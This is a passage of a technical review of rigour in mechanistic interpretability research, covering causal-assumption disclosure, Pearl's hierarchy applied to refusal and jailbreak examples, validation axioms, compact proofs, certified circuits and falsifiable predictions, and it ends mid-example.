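Lin and Liu examined ten papers from 2023 and 2024 on circuits, activation patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing to see how often researchers state the assumptions their causal claims depend on.

| What they looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dedicated section on identification assumptions | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could show the claim to be false | 0 | 3 | 7 |
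| A validation score in place of identification assumptions | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The six papers in the "partly" column of the first row discussed some assumptions but did not give them a section. The last row counts papers that offered a score, such as a circuit's faithfulness or the success of an alignment search, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions the claim needs. Lin and Liu's slogan is "validation is not identification", where they use "validation" to mean doing well on such a score, which is less demanding than passing tests that rival explanations would have failed. Both papers that kept scores and assumptions apart were critiques of existing methods, one by Makelov and colleagues on activation patching and one by Marc Canby and colleagues on probing.

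The audit provides useful examples, but it can't show how common the problem is, because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person did all the coding. Lacking a dedicated section also matters less than leaving out the assumptions themselves, and six of the ten papers did discuss some of them.

Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two human coders. They again report that no paper had a dedicated section on assumptions, and they treat this as their most robust result. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. An abstract has no room for such a section, so the count of 0 out of 30 doesn't show whether the full papers have one.

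The coders also agreed poorly about disclosure. They gave the same answer for 57% of the papers (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that gave a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how they settled disagreements. They argue that the poor agreement strengthens their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to find. It could equally mean that abstracts are the wrong place to look for them.

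### A disclosure norm

The norm that Lin and Liu propose has five parts, and they want conferences to add it to their submission checklists.

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, name the identification strategy, which is the method and reasoning meant to support the claim.
3. List the identification assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
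4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

If the paper on the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small stated its assumptions explicitly, its abstract would describe its claim as causal and based on activation patching. The main text would then state the assumptions that the circuit includes all the paths the model uses for the task, that patching doesn't activate parallel circuits, and that the difference between the two names' logits captures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues did test whether their circuit was complete, so they would partly have been linking existing tests to the claim that depends on them.

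Lin and Liu say the norm applies only to papers that use causal language, so anyone who objects that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need the apparatus of causal science can describe their findings in other terms. But an author could then avoid the norm by dropping the word "cause" and still leave readers with the same impression. Lin and Liu also recognise that authors might fill the required section with boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to watch for it.

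The norm would help by making papers easier to criticise, but writing down an assumption doesn't make it true. A list of assumptions can also be too general to help. For example, one of the assumptions Lin and Liu give for causal abstraction is that "the search finds genuine alignments". This rules out parasite features in principle, but gives no method for finding them.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

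A claim can go beyond what the experiment shows even when the paper lists its assumptions. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy to separate three kinds of evidence: observations, interventions and counterfactuals. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests unless someone words the request in a way that gets round the refusal (a jailbreak).

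| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: some activations predict whether the model refuses | One can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new jailbreaks |
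| Counterfactual: on one jailbroken prompt, a certain change would have made the model refuse | The change would have worked in this run | The change would work on other prompts |

A correlation between certain activations and a refusal doesn't show that the model uses those activations to compute the refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both. Intervening on the activations can rule this out, but it shows only that changing them is enough to change the output. Changing other activations might be enough too. The claim that the model *needed* these activations on a given prompt is counterfactual, because it is about what would have happened without them.

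In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. For instance, a paper might say that a model "encodes" a property when the evidence shows only that a probe can predict it. The figure depends on how readers understand such words, and they acknowledge that some of this wording may just be convention in the field.

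The distinction between observations and interventions is important for neural networks, as the history of probing showed. The distinction between interventions and counterfactuals is less of an obstacle than it is in medicine, where a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. A researcher can run a network on the same prompt with and without a change and, if the network is deterministic, see exactly what the change would have done.

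She still has to say what she is holding fixed. In the model with a backup head, the total would have been lower without head A if C had stayed at 0, but not if C had been free to respond. Joshi and colleagues point out that counterfactuals in general require this choice, and they leave open when activation patching gives the same answer as a properly specified counterfactual. So the main difficulty for neural networks seems to be stating the question precisely, because once she has done that, she can often run the experiment.

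Even evidence of the right kind may be consistent with several hypotheses. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but bringing a magnet near them reveals the difference. Similarly, if every positive review in a dataset is about films and every negative one is about restaurants, no analysis of that data alone can separate a network's variable for sentiment from its variable for topic. The researcher needs reviews in which sentiment changes without topic, or topic without sentiment.

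### Choosing the variables

All of this assumes that the researcher has already defined her variables. She can use causal inference to work out what follows from those definitions, but not to choose them. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made this point in 2016 about whether obesity causes death. That question has no definite answer until someone specifies the change in weight and how it would come about, because dieting, surgery and illness may have different effects.

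Claims about language models can be vague in the same way. Suppose a researcher tests whether an attention head makes a model more truthful by asking it 100 questions with and without the head. Without the head, the model gives 70 true answers and 30 false ones. With it, the model gives 50 true answers, 10 false ones and 40 responses of "I don't know". The head made the model less truthful if truthfulness means giving true answers, but more truthful if it means avoiding false ones. Both effects were measured correctly, and the researcher can't use a theorem about causation to decide which one counts as a change in truthfulness.

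The strongest version of this objection holds that every choice of variables is subjective. On this view, only a person looking at examples can judge whether a variable means what its name suggests, and more finely targeted interventions don't help. Researchers should therefore publish their definitions and labelling procedures, so that others can check a sample and propose improvements. This is good advice even if one rejects the argument for it, particularly for concepts such as honesty or helpfulness, because defining them involves many decisions that a short label doesn't show.

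But the objection is less convincing when applied to the steps of an algorithm. A researcher may choose to ask whether a neuron in an XOR network computes x OR y, but swaps can show that it computes something else. Although the choice of variables determines which questions a study can answer, the evidence can still show that a proposed variable is wrong.

### When different coordinates carry the same meaning

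Some of the freedom in choosing variables is harmless. For example, the circle that represents weekdays in language models takes two coordinates to describe. Two researchers might draw the axes at different angles and disagree about what the first coordinate means. But if each copies both coordinates from a run about Monday, they make the same intervention. Their descriptions belong to one equivalence class, a set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. An explanation can be identifiable in the sense that the evidence narrows the candidates to its class, even if not to a single member.

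This is useful only if the members agree about everything that matters. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, worked out when they do for explanations in which each concept has its own block of coordinates. Results on block identifiability show that, under certain assumptions, a method recovers each block as a whole but not the coordinates inside it. Zaghw and colleagues asked which changes of coordinates, T, are guaranteed to preserve every causal abstraction built on the blocks. Their theorem gives the answer

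T = σ ∘ D,

where D is any reversible change inside each block and σ moves coordinates to new positions. The researcher has to update her alignment map to match. Rotating the circle of weekdays is a change of type D, so it is safe.

Mixing two blocks is not safe in general. Suppose two concepts each occupy one binary coordinate, x1 and x2, and we switch to the coordinates y1 = x1 XOR x2 and y2 = x2. This loses no information, but reading the first concept now requires both coordinates. Setting x1 to 0 now means copying the value of y2 into y1, so the value written depends on the input, whereas before it was fixed. Mixing blocks can preserve a particular abstraction by luck, but it will break at least one that someone could have built on the same blocks.

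Genuinely different explanations still compete despite the theorem. For example, algorithm A for XOR merges two inputs that algorithm B keeps separate, so no reversible change of coordinates turns one algorithm's variables into the other's.

It also has demanding conditions. Both the network and the algorithm must be deterministic, which a trained network usually is once its input is fixed. Interventions must set whole blocks to fixed values, which the researcher can arrange. But she must also start with the correct division into blocks, one concept for each block, and an exact causal abstraction. These are largely what she hoped to discover, and trained language models are not known to meet these conditions.

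Zaghw and colleagues leave finding the blocks and testing on real networks to future work. Their experiment used artificial data and autoencoders whose structure matched how the data was generated. They trained a reference autoencoder and ten others, kept the four that reconstructed the data accurately, and transferred edits to them from the reference. The edited outputs were close to the correct ones, with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012. This shows that the idea can work in nearly ideal conditions, although six of the ten autoencoders were too inaccurate to try it on.

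### Recognising the same algorithm in two networks

Equivalence classes also let researchers compare two networks without explaining either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. If a small model turned out to be equivalent to a large one on some task, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learned to the large one.

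One way to estimate whether two networks are equivalent is to make a variant of the first by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether the first network's activations are closer to those of its variant or to those of the second network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear function can turn one into the other with little error. The same comparison is then repeated starting from the second network, and the whole procedure is run many times. If the two networks run the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, which gives a score, called congruity, near 1. Congruity is 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant.

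Sun and Toneva tested this on 600 transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Each transformer used one of six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Congruity was high between networks that used the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it seems to reflect how much two algorithms differ. On IOI, congruity averaged 0.73 within one of the two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, though the test wasn't fully independent, because Sun and Toneva used those circuits to decide which parts of the models they could change.

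They also prove bounds on how far apart two explanations can be. If d is the difference between the two networks' activations, then

distance between explanations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

distance between explanations ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (Lip + 1).

Each κ measures how much the networks that implement one explanation can differ among themselves. The other terms come from the theorem's conditions:

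- The activations in each layer must be close to a linear function of the output, and the output to a linear function of them, with errors below δ₁ and δ₂.
- The outputs of the two networks may differ by at most Δ.
- A small change in the circuit may change the activations by at most Lip times as much.
- The distance between networks must depend only on certain observable parts, which one can recover from the activations with an error below ω.

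The upper bound also requires that the first network's architecture can implement the second explanation.

How useful the bounds are depends on the size of these terms. Suppose the activations are nearly the same, with d = 0.1, and all the errors are 0, but each κ is 2. The explanations could then be up to 4.1 apart, so the similar activations would be weak evidence that the algorithms match. If researchers allow any alignment map, as in Sutter and colleagues' triviality theorem, κ is as large as it can be. The lower bound can also be weak. With d = 3, combined errors of 1 and Lip = 3, it guarantees only that the explanations are at least 0.5 apart.

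Sun and Toneva argue that their conditions are reasonable, partly because researchers usually obtain representations by averaging activations or applying linear functions to them. That doesn't establish how large the terms are in GPT-2 or Pythia, so we don't know whether trained language models satisfy the conditions closely enough for the bounds to be informative. For now, the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorems are. Even a perfect congruity score would leave the shared algorithm unknown, and a researcher who wants to identify it would still have to explain one of the two networks.

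## Checking every step of the explanation against the network

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares only outputs, so an explanation can score 100% and still be wrong about an intermediate step. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the intermediate values as well. It states four conditions, called axioms, that relate each step of an explanation to a step of the network. The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a computer science technique for analysing a program through a simplified version of it.

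### Translating in both directions

To apply the axioms, a researcher cuts the network into steps, such as its layers, and writes the explanation as a program with the same number of steps. The network passes lists of real numbers from one step to the next. The explanation passes symbols, such as "true" or "the third clause is x1 OR x2". Two functions translate between them at each step i:

- The *abstraction function* α_i turns the network's activations after step i into symbols. It does the same job as an alignment map.
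- The *concretization function* γ_i turns symbols into a full set of activations, from which the network can carry on.

For the XOR network that runs algorithm B, α could set r to 1 if neuron 1's activation is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, and set s from neuron 2 in the same way. γ could set each neuron's activation to the value of its symbol, 0 or 1.

In a trained network, many sets of activations correspond to the same symbol, so γ has to map that symbol to one set and discard the differences among them. If the network was using those differences, its output may change, and a change would show the researcher that her explanation left something out.

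### The four axioms

Let N_i(x) be the network's activations after step i on input x, and let N(x) be its final output. Let R_i(v) be the output the network gives if it continues from activations v after step i. On the explanation's side, e_i is step i alone, and E_i(x) is the set of symbols the explanation reaches after i steps when it runs by itself from the input. For every step, each of these equations must hold on at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs:

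1. *Prefix equivalence*: α_i(N_i(x)) = E_i(x). If the explanation runs by itself up to step i, its symbols match the network's activations there.
2. *Component equivalence*: α_i(N_i(x)) = e_i(α_{i−1}(N_{i−1}(x))). If step i of the explanation starts from what the network actually had after the previous step, it gives the right symbols.
3. *Prefix replaceability*: R_i(γ_i(E_i(x))) = N(x). If the explanation does the first i steps and the network does the rest, the output stays the same.
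4. *Component replaceability*: R_i(γ_i(e_i(α_{i−1}(N_{i−1}(x))))) = N(x). If the explanation takes over step i alone, the output stays the same.

The smallest ε for which all four axioms hold measures how inaccurate the explanation is. It applies only to the chosen distribution of inputs and way of dividing the network into steps. The division matters because a researcher who treats the whole network as one step has no intermediate values to compare, so the axioms require only the right output.

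### How errors compound

The prefix axioms matter because small errors in individual steps can add up to a large error in the whole explanation. Suppose an explanation has ten steps, each of which disagrees with the network on at most 5% of inputs. If the steps fail on different inputs, at least one step fails on up to 50% of inputs. By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, so the whole explanation is guaranteed to agree with the network on only 50% of inputs. With 20 such steps, the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees any agreement.

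The real figure is often better. All ten steps would be right on 0.95^10, or about 60%, of inputs if the failures were independent, and on 95% if the failures all fell on the same inputs. A later step may also cancel an earlier mistake. The researcher can't tell from the component checks which of these cases holds, so they have to run the explanation from start to finish.

In general, replaceability lacks even a weak guarantee of this kind. Palumbo and colleagues could derive one only by assuming that γ exactly reverses α and that no step of the network loses information.

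### Estimating the error rate

Nobody can check the axioms on every possible input of a large network, so Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε from a sample. They count how often each equation fails and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard one for proportions. If an equation fails on 10 of 1,000 inputs, the observed failure rate is 1%, but they would report about 1.7%.

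If the equation never fails in n random inputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is the ε that solves (1 − ε)^n = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n. For 1,000 inputs this gives 0.3%. A researcher who sees no failures in 1,000 random inputs can therefore be fairly confident that the equation holds on at least 99.7% of inputs from the same distribution.

She can't conclude that it always holds. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in her sample. The interval also doesn't cover inputs from another distribution, or inputs chosen to cause a failure. It is valid only if she fixed the explanation and both translation functions before looking at the sample.

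### A transformer that solves logic puzzles

Palumbo and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer on 2-SAT, a problem about logical formulas such as

(x0 OR x1) AND (x1 OR NOT x2).

Each bracket is a clause. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The formulas in the study had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model had to classify each one as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. It classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

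The recovered algorithm has three steps. The first layer parses the text into a list of clauses. Part of the second layer then tests assignments, of which there are only 2^5 = 32. Of the 512 neurons there, only 34 noticeably affect the answer, and each responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. The last step outputs "satisfiable" if any of the 34 neurons is on.

The rule for when a neuron turns on can be complicated. Neuron 29, for instance, is on if one particular assignment satisfies the formula and two others do not. Palumbo and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to capture such rules. They also tried a simpler explanation, in which each neuron has a list of assignments and turns on if any of them satisfies the formula. The next table gives the upper bounds on ε for the decision-tree version.

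| Axiom | Parsing | Trying assignments | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The parsing step matched on all of the roughly 80,000 test formulas if "x0 OR x1" and "x1 OR x0" count as the same clause. If the order must also match, ε is 84.9%. Ignoring the order is reasonable here because it makes no logical difference and hardly affects later steps, but the change in ε shows how much a result can depend on what counts as equal.

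The 18.2% is high for an explanation that gets the final answer right so often because all 34 neurons have to match at once. If their errors were independent, an error rate of about 0.6% per neuron would produce it. Most of these errors don't change the result of the final step, because one neuron wrongly off doesn't matter if another is on. The component equivalence results and the union bound guarantee only 81% agreement at the output, but the measured agreement was about 99%.

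The simpler explanation had an ε of 30.9% for the middle step, so it was clearly worse than the decision trees at predicting which neurons are on. Yet its final answers disagreed with the model's on at most 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the decision trees. A researcher who compared only outputs would have preferred the explanation that was less accurate about the inside of the network.

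To test the prefix axioms, Palumbo and colleagues deliberately damaged the explanation by replacing each parsed clause with a random one 1% of the time, so that nearly 10% of formulas had at least one wrong clause. The component scores for the later steps didn't change, because those checks start from the network's own activations. The damage did show up in prefix equivalence, where ε rose from 18.2% to 21.2% for the middle step and from 1.3% to 3.2% for the final answer.

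One result casts doubt on the last step of the algorithm. α counts a neuron as on if its activation is above 0.5, but γ writes an activation of 2. When Palumbo and colleagues removed this amplification, prefix replaceability for the middle step worsened, with ε rising from 1.3% to 24.9%. The network adds up the neurons' activations, with a weight of about 3 or more on each, and the sum has to outweigh a negative contribution of up to 6. A neuron at 0.5 with a weight of 3 adds only 1.5, so several such neurons must be on together. At 2 it adds 6, which is enough by itself. So the claim that any one neuron can settle the answer holds for the activations that γ writes, but not for every activation that α counts as on. Palumbo and colleagues say they chose the two thresholds to keep the explanation simple.

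### Modular addition

The second case study re-examines an explanation that other researchers had already published. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, which means that it keeps the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. According to them, the model

1. represents the inputs a and b by their sines and cosines at five frequencies,
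2. combines these into the sines and cosines of a + b, and
3. picks the answer c for which the cosines of a + b − c, added over the five frequencies, are largest.

Nanda and colleagues gave evidence like that required by the two component axioms, but none for the prefix axioms. Palumbo and colleagues tested all four axioms and found no failures, which gives an upper bound of 0.0335% on ε.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because Palumbo and colleagues relaxed the exact equality that the axioms require. They rounded the values after the first step to three decimal places, since sines and cosines are continuous. After the second step, they counted two sets of values as equal if swapping one for the other didn't change the later computation in either the network or the explanation, which makes the equivalence axioms for that step close to another test of outputs. When they compared the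 values themselves, rounded to one decimal place, ε went from nearly 0 to 1, the worst possible result.

The explanation could be nearly right and still have an ε of 1, because ten rounded numbers have to match at once, and 0.349 and 0.351 round differently. The average distance between the two sets of values would have been more informative than either definition of equality. There is good evidence that the three steps produce the right behaviour when combined with the network, and weaker evidence that the network holds exactly the sines and cosines of a + b. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that defining equality by later effects limits what the equivalence axioms can validate.

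### What flexible translations can hide

The axioms don't limit how complicated α and γ may be, so a false explanation can satisfy them trivially if every layer keeps all the information about the input and the explanation always gives the same output as the network. Let α_i recover the network's input from the activations, then run the first i steps of the explanation on that input. Let γ_i take a set of symbols, find any input for which the explanation produces them, and return the network's ordinary activations on that input.

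Both equivalence axioms now hold with ε = 0, because α computes the explanation's symbols itself. Both replaceability axioms hold too, because if two inputs lead to the same symbols, the explanation gives them the same final answer, and so does the network. The construction resembles the triviality theorem of Sutter and colleagues, but is simpler because it doesn't require activations that no input produces.

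Even simple choices of α and γ can make a false explanation satisfy the axioms. The XOR network described earlier has an extra layer that only copies x and y, in front of the layer that carries r and s. Suppose a researcher claims that this extra layer computes p = x OR y and q = x AND y, and that the rest of the network computes p AND NOT q. Her α reads p as 1 if the two activations add up to more than 0.5, and q as 1 if they add up to more than 1.5. Her γ writes (0, 0) when neither symbol is 1, (1, 0) when only p is, and (1, 1) when both are. All four axioms hold perfectly, although the layer computes neither p nor q. Requiring α to be a linear function followed by a threshold would not rule out her explanation, because her α already has that form.

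She would do worse if she made the same claim about the layer that carries r and s. That layer has the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the claim requires different symbols for them. No α can map the same activations to two different symbols, so prefix equivalence fails on at least one of the four inputs. The equivalence axioms therefore count against an explanation that says a layer still has information it has discarded.

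Palumbo and colleagues discuss a similar example from a 2023 critique of causal scrubbing by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues. Part of the network holds 1/x, but according to a false explanation it holds x. Swaps can't separate the two claims, because each value determines the other, and neither can unrestricted translations. Requiring α to be strictly linear does separate them, since a straight line meets the curve 1/x in at most two points for positive x. Palumbo and colleagues add that an analyst who wants the complexity in the explanation, not in the translations, would prefer the true account. That preference is sensible, but it isn't one of the axioms.

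Another gap in the axioms is that they don't require γ to write only to the activations that α reads. Suppose the layer that carries r and s also contains copies of x and y that no later neuron uses. Someone could wrongly explain the network as computing its answer from those copies. The explanation would satisfy all four axioms, because α reads x and y correctly from the copies and γ restores the whole layer, including r and s, so the output never changes. An interchange intervention would reveal the error, because swapping only the copies between two inputs would have no effect on the output.

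The translations in the 2-SAT study left much less room for this, since α for the middle step only tests whether each neuron is above 0.5. A useful check for any study is whether an equally simple α could read the same symbols from the raw input. If it could, reading them from a layer is not evidence that the network has computed them.

Palumbo and colleagues describe the axioms as a minimal set that they believe is necessary but perhaps not sufficient. They sketch two more as a goal for future work, both based on a hypothetical compiler that turns the explanation back into a neural network. The weaker axiom requires the compiled network to have the same architecture as the original, and the stronger one requires the same weights as well. The weaker axiom would not distinguish the two XOR algorithms, because both fit the same architecture. The stronger one would, but a trained network will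 rarely have exactly the weights that a compiler would produce.

The axioms also work less well when a network has backup parts, which can hide the effect of replacing one part with a wrong value. Palumbo and colleagues suggest replacing every combination of parts, but say nobody could check this efficiently.

They also sketch how to apply the axioms to the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small, but they don't run the test, because the published explanation is incomplete. It doesn't specify how the model combines the outputs of several heads that do the same job, or exactly what information one group of heads passes on. This favours step-by-step checking, because the explanation has to define each step before anyone can test it.

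### Explanations as compact proofs

A stricter approach replaces sampling with proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge an explanation by whether it helps to prove that a network performs well. Running a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but takes a huge amount of computation. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof, which calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the network's weights. A proof's length is roughly the amount of computation it takes.

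The test case was a set of 151 transformers, each with a single attention head, trained to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The explanation is that the head attends more strongly to larger numbers, with attention growing by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to.

The 102 proof strategies use different amounts of this explanation. One relies on the fact that the head outputs a weighted average. Roughly speaking, if none of the smaller numbers can mislead the model on its own, no mixture of them can either. The proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers.

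| Proof strategy | Computation (operations) | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with the size of a number | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and guarantees almost as high an accuracy. Shortening the proof further removes less length and weakens the guarantee more, and some of the other short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 28%, or practically zero. The models' real accuracy was the same throughout, so the weaker guarantees come from details that the explanation misses. Consistent with this, the bounds were tighter for models whose attention pattern was closer to the simple one in the explanation, even among proofs of similar length.

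A false explanation can't raise the score in a proof, but it can with a trained alignment map. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) require the program that calculates the bound to be sound. The program may use the explanation as a guide, but it must never overstate the network's accuracy, even if the explanation is false. A bad explanation leads only to a loose bound or a long calculation.

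Wu and colleagues used this approach to compare rival explanations of small networks that take two reorderings of five objects and output the result of applying one after the other. Two earlier papers had explained such networks with different algorithms. Wu and colleagues found structure in the weights that both papers had overlooked, and proposed a third explanation that partly unifies them. The program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates how far the correct answer's score exceeds the next highest. It then bounds how much the real network's outputs can differ from the ideal ones.

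Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get any useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the new explanation captures more, because someone more ingenious might find a useful bound using the earlier ones. The bounds for the other 55% of networks were lower, so the explanation may be less complete there.

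*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to score any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. This partly answers how to measure simplicity, because whether "AND NOT" counts as one operation or two makes little difference when one proof is millions of times longer than another. But the proof establishes a bound on the network's accuracy, and two different algorithms could in principle support equally short proofs of the same bound. A proof may also be short because of one property of the explanation, such as a symmetry that lets one calculation cover many inputs. The proof then supports that property more than the rest of the explanation.

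The main obstacle is unexplained noise. Ordinary ablation replaces the parts that an explanation leaves out with typical values, but a proof has to assume the worst values they could take. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5, and ten unexplained parts can each shift that lead by up to 0.1. If the shifts are independent and random, they usually add up to about 0.3 or less, so the answer stays correct. In the worst case they add up to 1, so the proof can't guarantee that the answer is correct.

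Gross and colleagues had this problem even with a single attention head. When they simplified three of its matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became useless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short reason why the noise stays small. If they are right, compact proofs may fail for a large model even when the explanation is essentially correct. They suggest relaxing the worst-case requirement to an argument about typical cases, which would give up part of a proof's appeal.

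### Circuits with guarantees

More recent work proves narrower claims about larger networks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, deal with circuits, which say where a computation happens but not which algorithm it follows. A circuit that agrees with the full network on a sample of images may disagree after a tiny change to one of them. They therefore require that, for every input z within a certain distance of the sampled images,

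‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ,

where δ is the largest difference in output that the researcher tolerates. There are infinitely many such inputs, so testing them one by one is impossible. Instead, Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input, and give it to a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output over a whole region. They prove a similar guarantee for the values that replace the activations outside the circuit. This deals with the worry that an ablation result depends on whether the researcher used zeros or averages.

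They compared a search that tests circuits on samples with one that keeps a circuit only if the verifier approves it.

| Image dataset | Sample-tested circuits that hold throughout the region | Time per sample-tested circuit | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 991 s |
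| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All of the verified circuits hold throughout the region because the search rejects any that don't. The more important result is that the ordinary circuits did so badly. The verified ones were only slightly larger, so robustness did not require adding most of the network back. However, the guarantee covers only small regions around particular images, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

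They also distinguish several senses in which a circuit can be minimal, using a toy network that combines six parts by XOR:

- Part 1 computes x2.
- Parts 2 and 3 each compute x1.
- Parts 4 and 5 each compute x1 XOR x2.
- Part 6 always gives 0.

The whole network outputs x2. Parts 1, 2 and 3 together give the right output, and removing any one of them breaks the circuit, so it passes a simple test of minimality. But removing parts 2 and 3 together leaves part 1, which gives the right output by itself. Under a stronger definition, a circuit is minimal only if removing any set of its parts breaks it. Five different circuits meet this definition. One is part 1 alone, and another is parts 2 and 4 together, which work because x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) is x2. Requiring the smallest possible circuit leaves only part 1, but this doesn't show that the network relies on part 1 more than on the others. A proof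 of minimality can thus leave several candidate circuits, or select one for a reason unrelated to how the network works.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a different weakness, which is that a circuit can change when someone adds or removes a few examples from the data used to find it. Their method runs any existing search many times, each time on a random part of the examples. A component counts as in the circuit if a large enough share of the runs include it, and as out if a large enough share leave it out. Otherwise the method abstains. If τ is the required share and p is the chance of deleting each example, the decision is stable against

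r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

changes to the examples, rounded down. With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, for instance, adding, removing or replacing up to four examples can't reverse it. The reason is that a change matters only in runs that keep at least one of the changed examples, and with heavy deletion many runs keep none of them. The guarantee itself is statistical, because the shares come from a limited number of runs.

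Anani and colleagues tested the method on image models and GPT-2 small. The certified circuits had up to 80% fewer components than ordinary ones and were up to 56% more accurate, including on unusual images that the search hadn't used. This suggests that some components that vary between searches appear only because of the particular examples used. But stability alone isn't evidence that a circuit is correct, because a search that ignored the examples and always returned the same arbitrary circuit would be perfectly stable, and all its components would be certified.

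## Predictions that could prove an explanation wrong

A wrong explanation can be stable, so researchers also need experiments that could count against it. An explanation is falsifiable if it implies that a certain result will not occur and someone can check whether it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a network's internals can't serve as evaluations of the network unless they are falsifiable.

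Lee and colleagues also point out that "prediction" is ambiguous. In machine learning, it usually means a model's output, such as the next word, while in science it means a statement of what should happen under specified conditions if a hypothesis is true. A researcher makes a scientific prediction when she says that a model will write "John" instead of "Mary" after she changes a certain attention head.

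### What makes a prediction strong evidence

How much a successful prediction supports an explanation depends on how likely the same result was under a rival explanation. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the explanation is true / chance if the rival is true).

Suppose a result has a 90% chance of occurring if an explanation is correct. If it has a 30% chance under a rival explanation, seeing the result triples the odds in favour of the first explanation over the rival. If it also has a 90% chance under the rival, the odds stay the same, and repeating the experiment doesn't help distinguish the two.

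A prediction should differ from what rival explanations predict. It should also be precise, because a vague prediction will often come true whatever the mechanism is. Many explanations imply that disabling a group of attention heads will make a model worse at a task, but few imply that a particular swap will change its answer from "tea" to "jam".

The predicted result must also be one that wasn't used to build the explanation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) requires a proposed mechanism to generate observations beyond those used to construct it. For example, an alignment map trained on 1,000 swaps may reproduce nearly all of them even if the network doesn't contain the proposed variable, so a high score on those swaps is weak evidence that it does.

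The researcher should fix the prediction, and the rule for judging it, before she sees the result. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a paper on human decision-making, notes that an analyst who can choose the test afterwards may favour her own hypothesis without realizing it. A result that was already known can still be good evidence if the explanation implies it without adjustment, but it is harder for other people to check that nobody adjusted the explanation to fit.

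### A discriminating swap

Suppose one researcher claims that neuron 1 of the XOR network carries q = x AND y, as in algorithm A, and another claims that it carries r = x AND NOT y, as in algorithm B. They run the network on (1, 1) and replace neuron 1's activation with its value from a run on (0, 0).

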